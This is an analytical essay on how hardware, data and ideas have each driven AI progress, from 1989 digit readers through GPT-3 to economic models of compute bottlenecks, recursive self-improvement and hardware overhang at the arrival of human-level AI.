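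Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for larger models, because they have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. They also think their 3.7-fold figure understates the value of newer designs. Many of these designs were meant to prevent failures in large training runs, and experiments too small to have those failures can't show the benefit.

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated the combined effect of all these sources of progress. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that did better on a set of 22 tests, and it cost about $73, nearly 600 times less. Gundlach estimates that hardware gave about 11 times as much peak computing power per dollar by 2024. If that figure still held in 2026, everything else together cut the cost about 54-fold. Many of the latest savings came from the speedrun, so at least for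 models of this size, methods developed to speed up training on text prediction also helped with other tasks.

Someone with an old computer could have obtained little of the gain from data. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the 2025 collection in Patel and Han's experiment came from scrapes of the whole web that another trained model had filtered. A researcher in 1990 could not have collected such text, even knowing exactly which text to collect, because there was no web.

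## Neural networks before and after cheap graphics chips

Neural networks are the best-known case of a design that people invented long before they had the hardware to use it well. Hooker dates backpropagation, the standard way to train them, to 1963, and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. It works backwards from a network's mistakes to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern at every position in an image, date from 1982. Yann LeCun's group combined the two ideas in its 1989 digit reader. Most AI researchers took another two decades or more to accept that deep networks, which process information in many layers, were promising.

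### From a workstation to a gaming card

MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything* quotes Moravec's price of about $10,000 for a typical Sun workstation in the mid-1980s. The Sun that LeCun's group used for the digit reader may have cost more. The network had few parameters because it used the same ones at every position in the image.

Graphics chips, designed for video games but also good at multiplying matrices, later made much larger networks practical. Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use them for another purpose had to rewrite the whole calculation as a series of drawing operations. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) mentions researchers who ran small networks this way in 2005, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language for general calculations on its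 cards, and much larger gains soon followed.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained deep belief networks, which learn regularities in unlabelled images, on an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card that cost a few hundred dollars. For most of the networks they tried, the card was 12 to 72 times as fast as the dual-core processor in the same computer. Published examples of such networks had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, but Raina and colleagues wanted 100 million. The card cut the training time for a network of that size from several weeks to about a day. To get this speed, they had to redesign the training method, because moving data to and from the card could take far longer than the arithmetic, which took only 0.5% of the time when they multiplied two large matrices.

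A year later, Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card for a much simpler method. They trained ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, by backpropagation to read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. Their best network had 12 million parameters and trained for 114.5 hours. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. More complicated methods had set the previous records of 39 and 40 mistakes.

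In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto trained the neural network AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in about a week and entered it in an annual image-recognition contest. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used that design for GPT-3 in 2020. The table gives rough hardware prices.

| Year | System | Hardware | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
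| 1989 | LeCun's digit reader | Sun workstation | $10,000 or more | Read postcode digits, with about 4% mistakes in Karpathy's reconstruction |
| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | One gaming card | A few hundred dollars | Trained 100 million parameters in a day |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | One gaming card | A few hundred dollars | Read MNIST digits with 0.35% mistakes |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Two gaming cards | $1,000 | Made 15% mistakes in the contest, against 26% for the runner-up |
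| 2017 | Transformer | Eight data-centre chips | Roughly $100,000 | Translated better than earlier systems |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Equivalent of 500 data-centre chips for a year | $5 million | Wrote fluent text and picked up tasks from a few examples |

The price of the hardware behind each advance fell until about 2010, when a student could afford it, and has risen steeply since.

### Why it took so long

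People have blamed the delay on slow computers, too little labelled data, training methods that failed in deep networks, and a lack of belief in neural networks. Under each explanation, we would expect something different to happen when gaming cards arrived.

If slow computers were the main obstacle for neural networks, old methods should have started working on faster machines with few new ideas. The 2010 digit result is a fairly good test of this, because MNIST dated from 1998 and backpropagation was much older. According to Cireşan and colleagues, earlier researchers had apparently trained the largest plain networks they could, on processors at least 20 times slower than those of 2010. The graphics card was about 40 times faster than a 2010 processor. At those speeds, the best network would have taken about six months to train on an ordinary processor in 2010, and more than ten years on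 one from the late 1990s.

Hooker also blames hardware for most of the delay. Ordinary processors handled matrix multiplication badly because all the data had to pass through a single channel to and from memory. Her claim that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on these processors is too strong, since LeCun's digit reader had several layers.

A patient researcher in the late 1990s could also have seen that large plain networks were promising. On the graphics card, these networks reached an error rate below 1% in under two hours, which corresponds to about two months on a processor of that time. In principle, 800 such processors could have finished the ten-year run in five days, but Cireşan and colleagues thought communication delays made clusters unsuitable for this kind of training. Google later found ways to use clusters. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*,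 by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, describes software for training a network on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores. A rich laboratory might therefore have been able to start earlier if someone had worked out how to coordinate the machines, so the obstacle was partly a shortage of ideas.

If a lack of labelled data was the obstacle, faster computers should have made little difference until someone labelled more images. AlexNet fits this explanation better than the digit result does, because it trained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection only a few years old. Three years earlier, in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) had worked with millions of small pictures from the web that lacked reliable labels. But he also had to spread the training over several computers to finish in a reasonable time. Labels alone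 would not have been enough for AlexNet either, because if graphics chips sped up its training fortyfold, as in the digit experiments, the same training would have taken a single ordinary processor more than a year.

Computation can also make up for some missing data. Cireşan and colleagues had only 60,000 training images, but they distorted all of them slightly before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The distortions alone took an ordinary processor 93 seconds per pass.

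The mathematical objection to backpropagation was that it multiplies the correction by a further factor at each layer. If that factor is a quarter, the correction shrinks to about a thousandth of its size after five layers, and the early layers hardly learn. From 2006, researchers avoided the problem by training the layers one at a time before training the whole network. Cireşan and colleagues wondered whether plain deep networks "just need more training time", and successfully trained some with up to nine hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Shrinking corrections were therefore not an absolute barrier, which would have stopped such networks on any computer.

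Depth may still have caused some trouble. Their nine-layer network made more mistakes than their best network, which had five layers, though the nine-layer network also had fewer parameters. Better methods helped too. AlexNet used a simpler response function and switched off parts of the network at random during training, and both changes also improved Karpathy's modernised digit reader.

Researchers tried large networks soon after cheap hardware arrived, which suggests that doubt about such networks was not the main obstacle. The GTX 280 went on sale in 2008, a year after CUDA, and both groups had reported results with it by March 2010. Doubt may still have played a part. Cireşan and colleagues asked why there was no literature on training really big plain networks on MNIST, and observed that the field had moved towards increasingly complicated methods.

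Slow computers also affected what people believed, so it is hard to separate belief from computation. On an ordinary processor, it could take researchers weeks or months per attempt to learn whether a deep network had failed or just needed more training time. A researcher who stopped early would have seen the same disappointing result in both cases.

Some researchers who worked on large networks named more than one obstacle. *Building high level features*, from Google's 2012 project that recognised cats, says its researchers had to scale up the dataset, the model and the computing power. Their images had 200 × 200 pixels instead of the usual 32 × 32, about 39 times as many, so each image provided more information but also took more computation.

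The history of neural networks is mixed evidence for flinching. Researchers published neural networks and kept running small ones for decades, so the idea was never lost. That counts against the fourth step of the flinching argument, in which later researchers don't inherit the designs that earlier machines couldn't run. But people did neglect the possibility that a much larger version of a familiar network would work well. Some may have dismissed it without thinking, but others had tried deep networks and found them no better than shallow ones.

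Good results came soon after graphics cards became affordable, which also suggests that people return quickly to a known design once they can run it. If so, little overhang builds up. The history of neural networks is not evidence about what happens to designs that nobody wrote down. Their success doesn't make it likely that another neglected method would succeed with more computing power, since people remember neural networks because they succeeded.

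### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from cases like this that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had proved more effective "by a large margin" than methods that rely on human knowledge. In his view, most researchers had worked as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

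Sutton gave four examples. In chess, most specialists had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as search. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods that needed more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

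The argument is strongest as a claim about timing. Suppose a researcher spends three years encoding expert knowledge that improves a system as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows only fourfold in that time, so the encoded knowledge gives the larger gain. After ten years, computing power has grown a hundredfold, and the hardware gain is larger.

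The knowledge would still be worth having if its tenfold advantage carried over to the faster machine. Sutton thinks it usually doesn't, because human knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it less able to use the extra computation. Researchers also become committed to their approach, and working on knowledge leaves them less time to work on making use of computation. So the field could be slow to adopt the methods that work best in the long run, even if every researcher made a sensible choice for a three-year project.

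The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. A convolutional network works well partly because its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also design the rest of the network and label its training images, which Brooks considered just another way to build in knowledge.

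The 2010 digit networks support him, although they seem to have succeeded by brute force. They had no convolution, but Cireşan and colleagues put knowledge of handwriting into the training data by choosing how to distort the images. They simulated small hand tremors, and they rotated 1s and 7s by at most 7.5 degrees, compared with 15 for other digits, because 1s and 7s look alike.

Sutton had already allowed for convolution and some other built-in regularities in vision networks, so part of the disagreement is about how much knowledge to build in. One commenter on Brooks's post suggested encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The kind of structure probably matters more than the amount. For example, people designed the transformer, and its advantage over the older LSTM seems to grow with computation. This fits both Brooks's point about ingenuity and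 Sutton's preference for methods that improve with scale.

Brooks also objected to the cost. University departments already could not afford the largest training runs, a situation he thought unsustainable, and progress in chips was slowing. He compared the 2,500 watts a self-driving car's computers needed with the brain's 20. He was right that only a few organisations could afford the largest runs, but those organisations went on to pay for much larger ones.

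Some specialised systems have also done well with little computation. *AI and Compute* (2022), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold trained for a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips, probably at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. CSET attributes this partly to more efficient algorithms and partly to a design tailored to the problem. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) criticises Sutton for seeing the aim of AI as creating a general problem-solver from nothing instead of solving problems directly. Someone who only wants to know the shape of a protein has no reason to share that aim.

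DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the rule has kept holding but asks which problems it covers. It might be limited to fields like those in Sutton's examples, where extra computation has plenty of data to work on. A program can play millions of games against itself, and recorded speech and photographs are plentiful. Sutton also chose fields where computation had succeeded. A fair test would need to include projects that bet on computing power and gained little, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project.

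### From the desktop to the budget

Once networks became too large to train on a few gaming cards, progress depended on how many chips a laboratory could buy and connect. OpenAI researchers found that the computation used to train the most prominent AI models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, far faster than chips improved.

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that companies could afford far larger training runs than they had tried. GPT-3's computation had cost about $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Jones thought a company could plausibly spend $1 billion on a run 100 times larger, and expected projects of that size within months. This is an overhang only in the sense that companies had room for larger training runs.

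Jones thought even $5 million was too high. Based on the price and peak speed of gaming cards, the same computation might have cost a fortieth as much. He suspected that other bottlenecks made that price unattainable, because otherwise someone would have trained GPT-3 much sooner.

He also considered other obstacles to larger training runs. GPT-3's chips amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies attempting runs 100 times larger could exhaust the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips might be much harder than connecting 500. He worried less about data, because the world's 130 million books alone held more than 10 trillion words.

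In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described GPT-3 as more than ten times the size of any earlier network, and noted that the benefits of size had continued when many people expected them to diminish. When a commenter asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, hadn't already trained such a model, Gwern replied under *Are we in an AI overhang?* that Google's two AI laboratories had the money but not the conviction. Gwern thought Google Brain was too focused on practical products, while DeepMind expected to build a brain-like system one module at a time. Two years later, Gwern reported that both had "moved enormously towards scaling".

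This is better evidence for lack of belief than the history of digit readers, because these companies could have bought the hardware in 2020. Their behaviour changed after someone else demonstrated the result. However, Gwern was judging their beliefs from outside, and the companies may have had unpublished reasons for caution.

Nine months after the post, no company had announced a training run close to 100 times the size of GPT-3's, and Jones called his post "shrill". He still thought the money was available, but persuading people to spend it had been much harder than he expected. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 64 times as much as GPT-3. The next step was roughly as large as Jones had predicted but came about two years later than he had expected.

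CSET concluded that growth in training compute would have to slow, and that it might already have slowed, since GPT-3 was below the trend. It calculated that if the 3.4-month doubling continued and computing got no cheaper, by June 2026 a single training run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, that would happen only eleven months later. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Ryan Carey had argued earlier, according to *On AI and Compute*, that even companies as large as Google and Amazon could sustain the trend for only about two and a half years.

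CSET also estimated the training costs of two hypothetical models. One, which it called GPT-4, had 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and would cost about $200 million. The other had 100 trillion parameters and would cost over $2 billion, which CSET considered affordable for a nation-state. The table converts CSET's figures to FLOP and compares them with Epoch AI's estimates for real models.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-3 |
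|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 64 |
| CSET's hypothetical GPT-4 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 120 |
| CSET's model with 100 trillion parameters | 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,400 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,600 |

CSET correctly predicted that the computation used in the largest training runs would stop doubling every 3.4 months. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, it grew a little more than fourfold a year, or about 1,600-fold over five years. The earlier trend would have increased it about 200,000-fold. But only about three and a half years after CSET's warning, xAI, a private company, trained Grok 4 with more computation than the run CSET had thought within reach of a nation-state.

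CSET also expected progress to come to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in computation. That is harder to check, because the answer depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grew. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, larger training runs contributed more than efficiency if efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for earlier language models, but less if it grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

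Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models, so outside estimates for the newest ones are scarce and uncertain. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. If so, OpenAI improved its main model without a larger training run, and its spending on training could no longer be reliably predicted from the most it could afford.

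## Economic models of ideas and computing power

Almost everyone agrees that AI research needs both ideas and computers. It is harder to estimate how many extra researchers could make up for slow machines, or how much faster machines would have to be to make up for fewer researchers, but an economic model requires both estimates.

### Moravec's staffing model

Moravec sketched a model of this kind in March 1998, near the end of his exchange with Hanson. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation with full support each cost $100,000 a year. He also assumed that a workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, that human-level AI takes 100 million MIPS, and that computing power per dollar doubles every year. The workstation therefore has to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings.

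With 1,000 researchers, the budget is $200 million a year, and AI arrives in year 20. Moravec then imagined dismissing some of the researchers and giving the others larger computers.

| Researchers | Computing power each | Year AI arrives | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 | 2,125 |
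| 10 | 100 workstations | 14 | 140 |

The last column, which Moravec didn't calculate, shows why he doubted the plan. The early dates hold only if the remaining researchers can make all the necessary discoveries in time, and the group of ten would have less than a hundredth of the labour for this. He thought many contributions depend on luck, and that a small group has too few chances to be lucky.

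If anything, Moravec understated how much hardware the small groups could buy, because he left out the salaries saved by dismissing the other researchers. Spending that money on hardware would almost double the last ten researchers' computing power again and let them finish about a year earlier. Other people would still have to wait, because in year 14 each AI would need a machine that cost $10 million a year. That cost wouldn't fall to $100,000 until about year 20, when the 1,000 researchers with workstations would have finished anyway.

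In this model, adding researchers does not change the date once there are enough of them. Hanson replied that Moravec also needed to say how many trials the discovery would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. A formula for the rate of successful trials with any combination of researchers and computing power, which economists call a production function, would be better still. People could use it to work out the best research plan.

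Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait for cheap hardware, and then hire millions of people. A million researchers could do 20,000 researcher-years of work in about a week. Real research can't go that fast, because people need the results of one experiment to choose the next.

### A formula for research output

Recent work on AI research mostly uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

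*R* = [*a* × *C*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *R* is the research output in a year, *C* is the computation available for research, and *L* is labour. All three start at 1. The weight *a* measures the importance of computation at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can replace labour with computation or the reverse. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that wants the same output at the lowest cost will increase its ratio of computation to labour by σ%.

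The table sets *a* to 0.5. Computation stays fixed in the second and third columns. The last two columns give the labour needed to keep output at its starting level after the laboratory loses some of its machines. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *L*.)

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | Labour needed with half the computation | Labour needed with a millionth of the computation |
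|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 2 times | 1 million times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 2.2 times | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

When σ is above 1, economists call the two inputs substitutes. A field with σ = 2 could lose all but a millionth of its computation and keep up its pace by employing four times as many researchers, so slow machines would hardly matter. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. With σ = 0.5, no number of researchers could make up for the loss of half the machines. Because the weights are equal, unlimited computers would likewise only double the output of a fixed group of researchers.

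By this formula, Moravec's plan for ten researchers would reduce output even if they also got the salaries of everyone he dismissed. Computation would double and labour would fall to a hundredth, so output would fall to 57% of its former level with σ = 2 and to 2% with σ = 0.5. But the formula adds up all the computation, as if a thousand workstations were as good as one supercomputer. Moravec wanted large machines because a single program might need one.

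### Estimates from AI laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The observations combine estimates of staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute. If companies switch strongly to computation when it gets cheaper relative to pay, σ is high.

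The first version measures computing only by its amount. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. At that value, a company uses nearly 400 times as much computing per employee when computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay.

The second version assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computation, as one would expect if researchers couldn't do without the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra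 experiments.

The same data therefore imply either that labour can replace computation easily or that it can't do so at all. If σ is 2.58, a large enough supply of AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is near zero, the researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu think progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

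The second estimate is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that a company can run the same number of large experiments every year. The second estimate also adjusts for training compute. Since research compute is a fixed share of training compute, it cancels out, and the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices.

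*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of research, and an error in the ratio would not matter if it were off by the same factor every year. But if people can't agree on the ratio in 2024, they have little reason to think it stayed constant for a decade.

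The first estimate also depends on how one measures the price of computing. An alternative calculation reduces σ from above 1 to 0.89, though Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

### How high the ceiling is

Before these estimates, people arguing about AI research borrowed values of σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used 0.7, a figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, this value implies that AI progress on today's chips could never exceed about six times its present speed, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever.

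Sceptics of a software-driven explosion have a good reason to expect computing power to limit how fast AI improves. People usually find out what works in machine learning by running experiments, which take computation. AI researchers could waste fewer experiments, but once they wasted none, they would need more computation to go faster. As the easy improvements run out, each new one probably also takes more experiments than the last.

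Tom Davidson disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. An earlier Forethought report that he wrote with Daniel Eth had used exactly 1, which he now considers a little too high. He gives several reasons why factories are a poor guide:

- The manufacturing data cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research might multiply labour by many thousands.
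- Over longer periods economists find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think quickly might do this in days or weeks.
- When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips.
- The data measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.

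The last point also applies to models of AI research. Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, having only Moravec's ten researchers would be much less of a problem if they were the right ten, and Moravec did say they should be the best.

Even if experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve, a sceptic can argue that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen a lot over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This is a strong reply to the view that progress depends only on large experiments,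 but a weaker one to the view that it also depends on labour, since the number of researchers grew a great deal in the same years.

Davidson based his range for σ on judgment rather than measurement. He considered what unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could do with today's chips, and talked to AI researchers about it. He decided that a maximum speed below 10 times the present one was implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, then worked out which values of σ would allow higher speeds.

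Near σ = 1, small changes in σ greatly change the ceiling. It is 32 times the present speed at σ = 0.83 and 1,024 times at 0.91, and existing data can't distinguish between those two values of σ. Both figures also assume that research labor and computation have equal weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If computation has the other two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8, which is low enough for Davidson to call it implausible.

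He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited computation at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Whether progress could feed itself

Even if AI labour can replace computation in research, progress on fixed chips might still slow down because ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, making their software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether this is enough to offset the growing difficulty depends on the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if returns are above 1, because each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and slows down if they are below 1.

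Tadepalli calculates returns by dividing the logarithm of annual efficiency growth by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The table compares this with other estimates he collected.

| Data | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Recent AI models and laboratory staff (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
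| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of these ranges include 1. Tadepalli's figure also attributes to staff any progress that came from extra machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead averages the growth of staff and of research computation, weighted by spending, and estimates that both grow about threefold a year. With that growth in inputs, Tadepalli's returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.84, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

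Tadepalli simulated his model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He warns that this isn't a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurred, and uncertainty about σ for only 2%. Almost everything in Whitfill and Wu's model depends on σ, but they use it for something different. Tadepalli's σ measures how well some research tasks can replace others, and he takes its value, 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of the economy. AI does a growing share of those tasks, and people do the rest. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the shortage of experiments that worries Whitfill and Wu.

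*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, avoids having to know σ. It asks how much more productive research becomes with each improvement in AI, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

1. Returns to research are about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.
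2. Raising efficiency by 1% adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. Each extra point on the index raises research productivity by some unknown percentage.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point increase in a model's score raises productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point, below the required 15%, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

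That conclusion is sensitive to the first number. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, and inputs still tripled, returns would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the paper cites a survey of technical workers in which the top of the range was a twofold gain in productivity, and that would be only 4% a point. Inputs may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now large, the growth would raise the threshold.

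In a July note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold, but describes newer systems as probably getting close to it.

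### One way of doing AI

Economists who infer σ from what laboratories buy assume that the laboratories know what is useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that if a company doesn't choose the cheapest combination of inputs, its spending reflects its beliefs about those inputs. This matters for the history of AI because researchers who avoided designs that needed a lot of computation would also have bought few machines to run them.

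Moravec's figures allow a crude estimate for the period before 1990. Between the 1970s and the late 1980s, the price of 1 MIPS fell a hundredfold, while computing power per researcher rose at most tenfold as researchers moved from shared machines to workstations. Ignoring changes in pay, this implies that σ was at most 0.5, compared with 2.58 for the companies from 2014 to 2024.

Computation appears to have been a poor substitute for labour before 1990 and an excellent one later. Perhaps deep learning gave researchers a new use for extra machines. Alternatively, the laboratories of the 1980s may have wanted larger computers but lacked the money, as Moravec mainly argued, or they could have used larger computers well but didn't realise it. The low figure for the period before 1990 is consistent with all three explanations.

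The recent estimates have the same limitation, because they come from companies that train large neural networks and from a few older fields such as chess. An undiscovered approach would have its own σ. If someone found a theory that predicted which designs would work, for example, researchers could manage with far fewer experiments. Nobody could predict that from OpenAI's or DeepMind's purchases, or use them to estimate how many researcher-years it would take to find such a theory. Hanson had asked Moravec how many trials AI would require, but nobody can count the trials an undiscovered method needs until someone has succeeded with it.

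## What spare hardware would change when capable software arrives

Nobody can say when someone will find the software for human-level AI, but if the hardware were already waiting, the software could be put to use quickly. People who own suitable computers would switch them to running it, which could take days, since nobody would have to build a factory first. Many copies would then run at once, giving the world a large number of human-level AI workers where it previously had none.

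### Counting the copies

The number of copies is the available computation divided by the computation needed to run one copy. Available computation depends on how many chips there are, how fast they are, how many of them their owners switch to the new program, and how much of their peak speed the program achieves.

Suppose companies own 2 million chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For the compute needed to run AGI, the table uses the two figures that *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* contrasts, the Metaculus median and Steven Byrnes's upper bound. The other percentages are guesses.

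| | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of all the chips | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Share of chips switched to the program | 10% | 80% |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 20% | 50% |
| Running compute per copy | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Copies | About 130 | 8 million |

The high count is 60,000 times the low one. The compute needed to run the software accounts for a factor of 3,000 in this gap, and the two percentages for a factor of only 20. The world now has more chips than these counts are based on, which raises both counts but doesn't narrow the gap.

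The share of chips that owners switch also depends on running compute, which determines what a copy costs to run. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a copy that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s costs 20 cents an hour. One that needs 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s takes 300 chips and costs $600 an hour, more than most professionals charge. Almost any owner would make money by switching at 20 cents an hour, but at $600 most of the chips would probably stay in their present use until the program became cheaper to run.

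Home computers matter only if the software needs little compute to run. Byrnes mentions an estimate that people had bought 130,000 RTX 4090 cards by early 2023, mostly for gaming PCs. If Byrnes is right about how much compute the software needs, those cards could have run roughly 100,000 copies. At the Metaculus figure, all the cards together could have run about 36 copies, and only if someone had found a way to link cards in thousands of homes.

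### From many copies to a fast takeoff

During "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, surplus hardware would let its owner run more copies of the AI, run each copy faster, or run a larger and perhaps cleverer system. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, emphasised speed, because software can move to a faster machine, while a brain runs at a fixed rate.

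In his summary of the 2010 talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg treated these uses as roughly interchangeable, with effective intelligence proportional to the amount of fast hardware. That is most plausible for running copies, since twice as many chips can run twice as many, and least plausible for making one system cleverer. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. If that pattern held, a thousandfold surplus of hardware would improve a single system by a few steps.

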